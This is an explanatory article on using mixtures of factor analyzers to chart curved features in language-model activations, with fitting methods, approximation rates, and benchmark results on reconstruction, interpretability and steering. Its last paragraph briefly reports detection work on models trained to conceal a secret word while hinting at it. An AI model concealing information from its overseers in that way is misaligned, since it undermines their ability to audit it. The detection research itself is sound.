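The point is 1.25 standard deviations from A's centre along A's long axis, which is a common distance for points from A. It is only half a unit to the left of B's centre, but that is five standard deviations, because B's standard deviation in that direction is 0.1. The density under A is about 139,000 times the density under B (exp((25.25 − 1.56)/2)), so A's responsibility is 0.99999.

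The result depends heavily on the noise variance. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.01, the two components would share the point equally, and if it were any higher, B would have the larger share. A fit that overestimates the thickness of its patches therefore behaves more like k-means.

The two long axes cross at (3, 0). This point lies on both lines, so k-flats could assign it to either. In the mixture, each component has limited extent, so distance along the line also matters. The point is half a standard deviation from B's centre and one and a half from A's, which gives B a responsibility of 73%.

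However, responsibilities are only relative. The point (50, 50) is hundreds of standard deviations from both components, yet B's responsibility for it is practically 1. Shafran and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, since an activation unlike anything in the training data still gets a component. You can detect the problem from the density p(x), which is almost zero at (50, 50), but not from the responsibilities alone.

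### Fitting the model

The best centres and axes depend on which points belong to which component, and vice versa. Expectation-maximization (EM) therefore alternates between assigning points to components and refitting the components, as k-means does, but it can divide each point fractionally among components.

The expectation step keeps the current parameters. For every data point and component, it computes the responsibility and the probable position on the patch. That position is a Gaussian with mean

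ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ),

where I is the identity matrix. This is the posterior mean of z. Its covariance is the first factor, (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹. For the point (2.5, 0) under component A, the mean is 1.247 and the standard deviation 0.05.

The maximization step keeps these estimates and updates the parameters:

- Each mixture weight becomes the component's average responsibility over the data.
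- Each centre and set of loadings comes from a linear regression of x on z, in which every point counts in proportion to the component's responsibility for it. The regression also allows for the uncertainty in z.
- Each noise variance becomes the average squared error that remains in that coordinate.

The point (2.5, 0) would count almost fully towards A's new centre and axis, and with a weight of about 7 in a million towards B's. For Tipping and Bishop's mixture, a PCA of each component's weighted data can replace the regression. A full round never lowers the likelihood, and repeated rounds lead to a local maximum. The user must choose the number of components and axes in advance. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest trying several values and keeping those that give the highest likelihood on data held out from the fit.

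Each round of EM goes through the whole data set, which is slow for a large collection of activations. Gepperth (2023), in *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gives this as the main reason to use stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Shafran and colleagues took this route. For each batch of B activations, they adjusted all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers

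−(1/B) Σ log p(xᵢ).

EM and gradient descent are closely related. Xu and Jordan (1994) showed that, for Gaussian mixtures, an EM step is the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by a particular matrix. Gradient descent also weights each activation's effect on a component's parameters by the component's responsibility for that activation.

Computing log p(x) seems to require inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for every component. Two standard identities avoid this. With L = I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ,

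Cₖ⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹WₖL⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ and log det Cₖ = log det L + log det Ψ.

With ten axes, L is only a 10 × 10 matrix, and Ψ is easy to invert because it is diagonal.

The starting point strongly affects the result. Shafran and colleagues ran k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and used the resulting centres as the mixture's initial centres. They gave the components equal weights, random loadings and a noise variance of 1 in every coordinate, then trained on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also tried two starting methods that needed less computation. Using randomly chosen activations as centres took slightly fewer training steps than k-means, about 26,000 against 28,000, but ended with a lower likelihood. Completely random centres took about 39,000 steps and often gave poor solutions, with the centres bunched together, probably because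 a component that starts far from the data has almost no responsibility for any activation and so hardly moves.

Gepperth did get random starts to work by moving only the centres at first and adjusting the axes and noise later. All ten runs converged on simple image data, but those mixtures had only 25 components, and the first phase does much the same thing as k-means. EM may also be more practical at scale than people tend to think. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) describes an approximate version that fitted mixtures with over 10 billion parameters to about 100 million images in under nine hours on a single processor.

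### A centre plus an offset

A fitted mixture splits each activation into a centre and a local offset. In general, Shafran and colleagues reconstruct an activation as

x ≈ Σ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ),

which is a blend of the reconstructions from all the components. When one responsibility is close to 1, this reduces to x ≈ μₖ + Wₖẑₖ. The centre says which region the activation is in, and the offset says where in that region it lies. In the example, (2.5, 0) becomes A's centre (0, 0) plus 1.247 times A's axis (2, 0), which gives (2.494, 0).

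The small error comes from the assumption that z is usually near zero, which pulls every estimate towards the centre. The pull grows with the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the reconstruction in the example would be (2, 0). Tipping and Bishop note that this pull makes the posterior mean a slightly worse reconstruction than PCA's, and they give a correction. Without it, the reconstruction error can make a patch look like a worse fit than it is.

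The formula can also be read as a sparse code, which makes mixtures easier to compare with sparse autoencoders. Szlam and Sapiro note the same connection for k-flats. The centres and loadings of Shafran and colleagues' largest mixtures form a dictionary of 352,000 vectors, and an activation with one dominant component uses 11 of them. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a mixture has to take these vectors from a single block, which consists of a centre and its loadings.

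Within a block, the individual axes are not unique. Let Q be any rotation of the coordinates in z. Replacing Wₖ with WₖQ leaves the covariance unchanged, because

(WₖQ)(WₖQ)ᵀ = WₖQQᵀWₖᵀ = WₖWₖᵀ.

The density, likelihood and responsibilities are the same for both sets of axes, so no amount of data can favour one set over the other. The data determine only the subspace the axes span and the variance in each direction within it. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the meaningful unit. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this freedom, because rotating its directions would usually make more latents active.

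This limits what a label for a single axis can mean. Suppose a region about films has two axes, one running from comedy to horror and the other from old to new. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two axes that each mix genre with age, and the model fits equally well. Which pair a training run finds may depend on its random start. A convention such as ordering the axes by variance makes them reproducible but doesn't make them meaningful. Conclusions about the region as a whole are safer. For instance, rotation doesn't change the distance between two activations in z, so an activation keeps the same nearest neighbours whichever axes the fit produced.

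A patch with only one axis doesn't have this problem, because the only choice left is which end is positive. A chain of such patches along a curve gives each activation one local coordinate, though the positive direction can flip from one patch to the next.

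## How many charts does a curved feature need?

The number of charts a curved feature needs depends on how much error is acceptable, how sharply the feature bends, its intrinsic dimension and how many axes each chart has. The circle is a good first example because its approximation errors all have exact formulas.

### A circle in K pieces

If points are spread evenly around a unit circle and the circle is cut into K equal arcs, each arc extends an angle h = π/K to either side of its midpoint. With the midpoint of one arc at angle 0, the points on that arc are (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between −h and h. The average of sin θ is 0 and the average of cos θ is sin(h)/h, so the arc's centre is (sin(h)/h, 0), slightly inside the circle.

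A chart with no axes, as in k-means, reconstructs every point on the arc as this centre. The mean squared error is the points' average squared length, which is 1, minus the squared length of the centre:

1 − (sin(h)/h)².

Now give the chart one axis. PCA chooses the vertical direction, parallel to the tangent at the arc's middle. The chart then reproduces sin θ exactly, and the only remaining error is the variance of cos θ:

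1/2 + sin(2h)/(4h) − (sin(h)/h)².

| Number of arcs | Error with centres only | Error with one axis each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.0077 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.00052 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.000033 |

Once the arcs are short, doubling their number divides the error by about 4 if each chart has only a centre, and by about 16 if each chart also has one axis. It takes 80 centre-only charts to match eight one-axis charts. A single chart with two axes has no error.

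For short arcs, the two formulas are close to h²/3 and h⁴/45. Similar formulas hold for any smooth curve. If a piece extends a distance a to either side of its middle, and R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there, the error is about a²/3 with centres only and a⁴/(45R²) with an axis added. The second estimate follows from a rule in *Manifold Denoising by Nonlinear Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2019) that a point at distance s from where a flat touches the curve lies about s²/(2R) from the flat. The error with centres only comes mostly from the length of the piece, and curvature hardly affects it. Adding an axis accounts for the length, so the remaining error comes only from the curvature.

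Tight bends can therefore require many charts. One part of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers completes a turn every 10 numbers. At eight charts per turn, 100 consecutive numbers would need 80 charts, which is hardly better than listing the numbers one by one. The parts with periods of 5 and 2 would need even more.

### Surfaces and higher dimensions

Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, derived general rates for a smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension d. With the best placement and a large K, the mean squared error is at most of order

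K^(−2/d) for K centres, and K^(−4/d) for K flats with d axes each.

For d = 1, these are the rates on the circle. The argument for flats starts with K well-spread points, which divide the manifold into regions with a diameter of order K^(−1/d). Within a region, the distance from the manifold to the tangent plane grows with the square of the diameter, so the squared distance grows with the fourth power, which gives K^(−4/d).

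The rates get much worse as the intrinsic dimension d rises. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 10^d times as many centres, or 10^(d/2) times as many flats, since flats only halve the exponent. For a curve, that is 10 times as many centres or about 3 times as many flats. For a surface, such as the colour paraboloid in Llama, it is 100 times as many centres or 10 times as many flats. For a ten-dimensional feature, it is 10 billion times as many centres or 100,000 times as many flats.

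The embedding dimension doesn't appear in either rate, and the results hold even for manifolds in infinite-dimensional spaces. This is the main theoretical advantage of charts over a single flat model, which needs as many axes as the embedding dimension. For flats, the constant in front of the rate depends on curvature averaged over the manifold, so one small, sharply bent region raises it only slightly.

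The rate for flats assumes a smooth manifold. Allard, Chen and Maggioni (2011), in *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets II*, proved that the distance from a patch to its best-fitting flat shrinks with the square of the patch size on a smooth manifold, but more slowly if the tangent planes turn abruptly. They confirmed the square law on three synthetic surfaces in 50 dimensions. On photographs of faces and images of handwritten digits, the improvement levelled off as the patches got smaller, which they took as a sign that the images don't lie on a smooth manifold. The same test would be useful for activations, because the existence of a manifold there is still partly an assumption.

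A small training set also limits how many charts are useful. Canas and colleagues give an extreme example with two training points on a 100-dimensional sphere. A single centre halfway between them gives an expected squared error of about 1.5 on new points, while a centre on each gives about 2. In their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere, the error on new data first fell and then rose as they added centres, unless the training set was large. They therefore suggest choosing K by the error on held-out data. For k-means, this gives nearly the same guarantee as knowing the intrinsic dimension in advance.

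### More charts or more axes?

By Budd and colleagues' theorem, a region should keep only the principal axes along which its variance exceeds λ, the cost of each coordinate. To see why, take a single region, in which the autoencoder can apply any map of the form

G(x) = UVᵀx + c,

where U has q perpendicular columns of length one. The best constant c makes the map send the region's average to itself. If X is the region's covariance matrix and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, the mean squared error is then

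tr(X) − tr(UᵀXU) + tr((V − U)ᵀX(V − U)).

The last term is never negative and vanishes when V = U, so the best map projects each point orthogonally onto a flat. The middle term subtracts the variance along that flat, which is largest when the columns of U are the top q eigenvectors of X, the region's principal axes. The remaining error is the sum of the discarded axes' eigenvalues, which are the variances along those axes. Keeping an axis removes its eigenvalue from the error but adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the total only if the eigenvalue is larger than λ.

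Budd and colleagues illustrated the result with 100 points in three clusters on a plane. K-means with one local axis per cluster had a lower error than a TopK autoencoder, which had a lower error than k-means alone.

The theorem doesn't determine how many regions to use, because its loss doesn't penalise adding them. On the circle with λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.02 for a single two-axis chart, 0.018 for four one-axis charts and 0.0105 for eight. With 19 or more arcs, the variance along each arc falls below 0.01, so the rule drops the axis and the model becomes k-means. The loss then keeps falling, to 0.003 with 32 arcs, and would approach zero if every point had its own centre. To get a sensible answer, one has to penalise extra regions or fix their number.

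One natural measure of a model's size is the number of vectors it stores. A chart with q axes stores q + 1 vectors including its centre, so eight one-axis charts for the circle store 16 and the single two-axis chart stores three. A flat model of a curve in six dimensions, such as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, stores seven vectors, while four one-axis charts store eight. Saving space is therefore a poor reason to use several charts for a single feature. They are useful because they shorten the code for each point from six coordinates to a chart number and one coordinate.

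Extra axes also reduce error faster than extra charts if the required error is low. On a smooth curve that keeps twisting into new dimensions, a second axis captures the bend and leaves only the twist, so the error falls as K^(−6) instead of K^(−4). Each further axis lowers the exponent by another two. But the second coordinate adds no information about the feature, because it is roughly proportional to s², where s is the first coordinate. The data therefore occupy only a thin parabola, and most of the chart is empty, as with a single flat model.

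Practical limits largely determine how many components a large mixture has and how many axes each one gets. Shafran and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reconstruction between 8,000 and 32,000 components. They gave every component ten axes as a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training manageable, so ten is not an estimate of any feature's intrinsic dimension. Even a region about a one-dimensional concept would get ten axes, and most of them would have to describe bending, noise or other concepts.

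### Noise and uneven data

Noise limits how much a finer division can help. Suppose the points on the circle have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 (variance 0.0025) in each direction. With four one-axis charts, the bend adds three times as much error as the noise perpendicular to the arc. With six or more, it adds less than the noise. Adding more charts still brings each flat closer to the underlying circle, but it barely reduces the total error. It also leaves each chart fewer points from which to estimate its axis.

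Changing the patch size helps distinguish real axes from curvature and noise. *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) describes how the data's spread along tangent directions grows in proportion to the patch radius, while the spread caused by curvature grows with the square of the radius. Noise stays about the same at every scale. In an example from *LatentGandr* (2026) with 100 directions, nine corresponded to intrinsic dimensions, the tenth reflected curvature and the other 90 were noise.

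A single patch size can be misleading. *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* (2011) notes that curvature can produce more directions of variation than the manifold has dimensions. Noise can too, and in *CA-PCA* (2023) enough of it made a Klein bottle, a two-dimensional surface, look four-dimensional. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) finds that the direct estimate of curvature from noisy samples is biased, so one can't simply measure the curvature and put it into the formulas above.

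Noise affects a point's coordinate differently from its reconstruction. Suppose noise pushes a point at the end of one of eight arcs, 22.5 degrees from the middle, outwards from radius 1 to 1.2. Its angle stays the same, but its coordinate on the chart's axis rises from 0.383 to 0.459, which matches a point at 27.3 degrees on the circle. The coordinate changes because the push, though perpendicular to the circle at that point, is partly along the chart's axis.

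With 16 arcs, the same push at the end of an arc produces an error of 2.3 degrees instead of 4.8. Doubling the number of charts therefore only halves this error, but divides the mean squared reconstruction error on the circle by almost 16. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) gives the general version. When points may lie off an m-dimensional manifold, computing a smooth function of position on it to within ε can require about ε^(−m) flat pieces with fixed perpendicular directions, instead of ε^(−m/2). In a language model, other features in the same activation can also push it off the curve, so enough charts for reconstruction may be too few for reading off the concept's value.

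When data are spread unevenly along a curve, the charts differ in size. For a curve with data density p and curvature 1/R, the patch length that minimises the overall squared error is proportional to (p/R²)^(−1/5). If one stretch of the curve has 1/32 of the data density of another and the same curvature, its patches should be twice as long, which makes the mean squared error there 16 times as large. A mixture trained on ordinary text would probably divide recent years more finely than those of the eighteenth century, because recent years appear more often. A mixture of factor analyzers maximises likelihood instead of minimising squared error, so the exact numbers would differ, but frequent values still count for more.

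Patches of uneven size can also be an advantage. *Adaptive Geometric Multiscale Approximations for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2016) compared patches of one size with patches that adapt to the data. On a Z-shaped manifold, which is less regular than a smooth one, error fell faster with the adaptive patches as the sample grew.

### Do the pieces match the model's own concepts?

A low error doesn't show that the network divides the feature where the charts do. On the circle, rotating all eight cuts together by any angle leaves the error unchanged. If the days of the week lay on a continuous, evenly filled circle, eight charts would fit it better than seven, even though there are seven days. Low error also doesn't guarantee that each flat follows a single stretch of the feature. *Tangent-based manifold approximation with locally linear models* (2012) therefore constrains how points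 may be grouped, so that the flats preserve the manifold's shape.

Statistical methods for choosing K don't solve this problem. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved a result about Bayesian mixtures that estimate this number from the data. If the true components differ even slightly from the assumed shape, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow. The estimate rises without limit because more data reveal smaller mismatches, which extra components can reduce. On two gene-expression data sets, the estimate looked settled at each sample size but was higher for larger samples. If the user sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up at that maximum.

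A noisy curve isn't a finite mixture of Gaussians, so the number of charts in the best fit to a curved feature should depend partly on the amount of data. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls such mismatches between model and data "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice".

How the error changes with K is more informative than the best K. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters, seven centres reduce the error to the noise level, and more charts hardly reduce it further. For a continuous curve with one-axis charts, the error keeps falling roughly as K^(−4) until it reaches the noise level. This difference could distinguish clusters from a curve, but it would not show whether later layers process any stretch of the curve as a unit. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the output, as Engels and colleagues did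 with the weekday circle.

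## What do charts find in language models, and are they useful?

Charts in language models mostly correspond to topics and individual words, and their centres have so far proved more useful than their axes. Most of the evidence comes from 12 mixtures of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They studied two layers in each of two models, layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which are about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each layer, they fitted three mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components. Every component had ten axes.

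### Topics and tokens

To find out what the components represent, the researchers sampled several hundred and collected 25 contexts for each, choosing tokens to which the component gave a high probability. They called a component narrow if its contexts shared one token or fixed phrase, and broad if they shared a theme but varied within it. GPT-5-mini labelled the components, and its labels exactly matched those of three human annotators on a sample of 29.

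The film component in Llama is broad. When Shafran and colleagues moved an activation towards the component's centre, words for genres became more probable, including "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance". Moving along its axes refined the theme. One axis promoted "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", another promoted "sitcom" and "television", and a third promoted "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

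The component for the token "National" is narrow. Its centre promotes words that often come after "National", such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship". One axis promotes "Register" and "Historic", as in the National Register of Historic Places, while others promote sports ("League", "Football", "Hockey") and government bodies ("Commission", "Committee", "Congress"). Gemma has a similar component for "developing", with axes for developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. In these narrow components, the centre identifies the word, and the axes carry information about its use and what is likely to follow.

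The data determine only the subspace that a component's axes span, so such tidy axes are partly luck. Shafran and colleagues present them as qualitative examples and warn that a single axis may not align with the main direction of variation in its region.

Larger mixtures had a higher share of narrow components. This share rose sharply in Gemma, but most of Llama's components were still broad in the mixture of 32,000. Gemma's activations therefore seem to cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect the models' architectures.

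They also labelled the axes, using the 12 contexts furthest along each axis in either direction. Axes in broad components more often separated contexts by meaning, and those in narrow components by form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Larger mixtures had more axes about meaning. These labels are less certain than the ones for whole components. Human annotators agreed only weakly on them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5-mini agreed with the humans somewhat better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.44.

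None of these examples is a curve like those for the year or the character count. A film region with axes for genre is a cloud with some internal structure, and ten numbers give an activation's position in it. Wider themes such as emotions tend to extend over several neighbouring components, so a long curve probably would too.

### How accurate are the reconstructions?

Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error of each mixture on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. They compared the mixtures with k-means and with public sparse autoencoders, which had about 65,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. Activations differ in scale between layers, so the errors can be compared only within a row.

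| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.066 |

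In the paper's reported results, the largest mixture was slightly more accurate than the sparse autoencoder at layer 18 of Gemma, and all three mixtures had less than a quarter of the autoencoder's error at layer 8 of Llama. These results are inconsistent with the paper's text, which says that the autoencoders had lower errors in every setting.

The Llama result is doubtful because k-means with 1,000 centres also beat the autoencoder there, by a factor of three. If the comparison were sound, replacing each activation with one of 1,000 fixed vectors would be more accurate than building it from a choice of 131,000 latents. More likely, something went wrong with the autoencoder at that layer, such as its inputs not being scaled the way it required.

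The other two rows match the text. The largest mixture's error was 35% higher than the autoencoder's at layer 6 of Gemma and 18% higher at layer 22 of Llama. Shafran and colleagues attribute the gap to the autoencoder's ability to combine its latents differently for every activation, while each mixture component always uses the same ten axes.

The largest mixtures also store more vectors than the Llama autoencoder, about 352,000 compared with about 262,000, counting one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each latent. But mixtures do give each activation a short code.

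In this test, the axes improved accuracy enough to justify the extra vectors. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of components. In every row, a mixture of 1,000 components, with only 11,000 vectors, was about as accurate as k-means with 32,000 centres, or more accurate.

Going from 1,000 to 32,000 centres reduced the error of k-means by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. By the rates that Canas and colleagues derived, 32 times as many centres should reduce the error about 1,000-fold for a curve and 32-fold for a surface. Whole activations therefore don't lie close to a single curve or surface, even if the values of one concept do. We would expect this if each activation is a sum of many features, though noise would have a similar effect.

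All of these errors were measured on ordinary text. The mixture reconstructs activations unlike its training data poorly, because it still assigns them to some component. Shafran and colleagues regard this as inherent to the method. They note that adding components can improve coverage of the training text but can't guarantee a good fit in regions that text never reached.

### Are the parts easier to interpret?

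The most striking number in the paper concerns interpretability. Any reconstruction of an activation is a sum of parts v₁, v₂ and so on. Shafran and colleagues define the interpretability fraction as the share of the parts' total length that belongs to interpretable ones:

IF = Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over the interpretable parts / Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over all parts.

A mixture has two parts, the centre and the offset, while a sparse autoencoder has one part for each active latent. On 50 activations per method, the mixtures with 8,000 components scored 0.96 on average and the autoencoders scored 0.29. About 75% of the autoencoders' active latents had no clear connection to the context.

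This comparison favours the mixtures in several ways, one of which is that the two methods faced different tests. A latent counted as interpretable only if its description on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for latents, was relevant to the token in question, so a wrong or vague description counted against the latent. A language model judged relevance, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.61).

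Graduate students judged the offset without having to describe it. They compared the ten activations nearest to the test activation within its component with the ten furthest away, and accepted the offset if the near ones shared a concept with the test activation that was absent or much weaker in the far ones. This is a sensible way to judge a subspace whose individual axes have no fixed meaning. But noticing that a group of examples have something in common is easier than writing a label in advance that fits the next example.

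The number of parts also affects the score. Suppose an activation's centre has length 10 and its offset has length 4. If the centre's description fits, the mixture scores 0.71, even if nobody can make sense of the offset. An autoencoder with 50 equally strong latents would need fitting descriptions for 36 of them to do as well. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) points out that activations share a large displacement from zero. Every centre includes this displacement, so the centre may often be the longer part. By the same measure, k-means could score close to 1 with its single part, even though it was the least accurate method in most of the comparisons above.

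People can usually make sense of a component and of an activation's neighbours within it, which is a useful finding. But the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 is not a good estimate of how much easier mixtures are to interpret. A fairer test would judge groups of latents by their neighbours as well, and compare methods at the same reconstruction error.

Plain k-means clusters beat sparse autoencoder latents by a similar margin on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment divided layer 20 activations into 64 clusters, then kept splitting each cluster in two until there were 2,048. A language model saw 20 snippets from one cluster and 20 from 20 different clusters, and had to say which set belonged together. It was right about 97% of the time for the clusters and about 79% for the latents. The result has a similar problem, because the 64 large clusters scored almost as well as the 2,048 small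 ones.

However, the judge saw only the 20 top-ranked examples for each cluster or latent. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw only the most typical 0.01%. Each of the autoencoder's 65,536 latents had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw about half of everything that activated the latent, including weak cases. The clusters might look much less coherent if the judge saw a random sample of their members.

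### Finding where a variable is stored

Labels show whether people can make sense of a component, but testing whether the model uses the same information requires an intervention. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for locating variables inside language models. A method has to identify the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. The test then copies that part from one prompt's activation into another's and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should.

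In the first task, RAVEL, the variables are the continent, country and language of a city. For example, copying the country from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. In the other task, MCQA, the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question's list of options.

In a mixture, the parts that can be copied are the component's identity and the local coordinates. Shafran and colleagues chose among them with desiderata-based masking (DBM), which uses examples with known correct outcomes to learn which parts to copy. The benchmark also applies DBM to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The DBM column below gives the results of applying it directly to the coordinates of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the strongest supervised method, learns the directions themselves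 from the same kind of examples. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
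| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, the mixtures beat PCA and the autoencoders every time, beat DBM in five of six cases, and were slightly ahead of DAS on continents. On answer position, DAS beat the mixtures by 12 points in Gemma and 21 points in Llama, where PCA and DBM also did better than the mixture.

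Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for each layer on the benchmark's own training examples, rather than using the large mixtures described above. They used 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The sparse autoencoders, by contrast, were general-purpose ones trained on broad collections of text. The results therefore show that a small mixture can organise activations from a known task well, but not that a mixture of 32,000 components already contains a usable representation of continents.

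The mixture's advantage also depended on the layer. The scores in the table are close to each method's score at its best layer. At layer 8 of Gemma, the mixture scored 56.0 on continents, against 66.7 for the autoencoder and 69.0 for DBM.

To test which parts of the mixture mattered in Gemma, Shafran and colleagues let DBM choose only among the centres. Scores on RAVEL hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. On MCQA, accuracy fell from 80 to 39, so the position of the answer depended on variation within regions.

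A single factor analyzer with as many axes as one of the mixture's components matched the mixture on RAVEL. On MCQA, it scored 35.0 in Gemma and 34.8 in Llama, less than half the mixture's score in Gemma and about half in Llama.

The RAVEL results therefore give little support for charts, since a single factor analyzer, which is flat, did as well as a mixture of many. The mixture's lead over PCA on that task must come from something it shares with the single analyzer, such as the way it treats noise.

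MCQA is better evidence, because neither centres alone nor one factor analyzer was enough. Shafran and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need local models. But PCA, which is also a single flat model, scored 77.9 and 74.3 on the same task. The factor analyzer had at most 50 axes, so it may have needed more axes rather than more regions. If so, the mixture's advantage is that it can represent the variable with only a few axes at a time.

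### Steering towards a centre

Steering means changing an activation while the model writes, in order to bring a concept into the text. A mixture gives two ways to do this:

f(x) = (1 − α)x + αμ and f(x) = x + Wv.

The first intervention moves the activation a fraction α of the way to a component's centre μ, since the centre is a location. The second adds an offset along the component's axes W, since the axes are displacements, and v sets the direction and size of the step.

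Shafran and colleagues tested steering with centres by having the model continue the prompt "I think that". They sampled 250 centres or latents at random for each method and layer, tried about 15 strengths for each, and generated eight continuations per strength. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c) and for fluency (f). The final score was the harmonic mean 2cf/(c + f), which is low if either rating is low. For each centre or latent, they kept the score at its best strength.

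In Gemma, the mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of the sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. The mixtures also usually beat the difference-in-means method, which adds the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. Adding more components did not consistently improve the scores.

ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction for each concept from labelled examples, beat all of these methods, and so did a prompt telling the model that it would discuss the concept. A prompt works better for a concept one can name, but a mixture of factor analyzers needs no labelled examples, so it could still be useful for steering towards concepts nobody has thought to label.

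The scores were low in absolute terms. In a preliminary comparison at layer 18 of Gemma, centres from the largest mixture averaged 0.24 out of a possible 2, against 0.195 for the autoencoder's latents. This difference is much smaller than the twofold gap in medians. The mixtures expressed their concepts more strongly but less fluently. At the same layer, the fluency rating was 0.86 for the largest mixture and 1.00 for the autoencoder.

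The preliminary comparison also confirmed that centres behave like locations. When the researchers added the centre to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.124. For the autoencoder, adding a latent's direction scored slightly higher (0.195) than moving towards it (0.177).

Moving an activation towards a centre also erases part of it. At α = 0.8, the highest value used, only a fifth of the original activation remains. "I think that" contains very little information to lose, so this test hardly penalises erasure. The experiment on Qwen shows the effect more clearly. It used a prompt ending in "import java" and replaced the last token's activation with one in the direction of a cluster centre. The cluster contained the token "org" in lines of Java code, and the model went on to import packages whose names begin with "org". The model behaved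 as if the last word had been a different one, which is closer to editing the prompt than to adding a theme.

### How far do centres go on their own?

If a chart's usefulness comes mostly from its centre, a method without axes should do well. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning is one such method, and it processes activations one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it falls within a distance threshold, and otherwise becomes the example for a new region. The user chooses the threshold, and the data determine the number of regions.

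Rumbelow tested whether these regions could detect 500 concepts in short texts, using layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled examples to pick the best region, then used that region to score new texts. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The regions averaged 0.937, and a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.911 under the same selection rule. Directions fitted to the labels reached 0.946.

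The regions did better than the autoencoder with about 5,800 candidates to its 16,000, and with roughly a thousandth of the training data. The benchmark should, if anything, have favoured the autoencoder, because its concepts came from descriptions of similar latents. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so many of the concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, and the test provides little evidence about subtler ones.

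The regions a text's tokens fall in carry a lot of information about the text, even without the rest of the activations. Rumbelow trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the share of its tokens in each region. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using 203 regions reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, and those using 20,295 regions reached 90.5%.

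Regions have also helped uncover hidden information. Other researchers had trained 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model, then listed the vocabulary tokens most similar to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one region. In two more, the top tokens were recognisably related to it, such as "novels" for "book".

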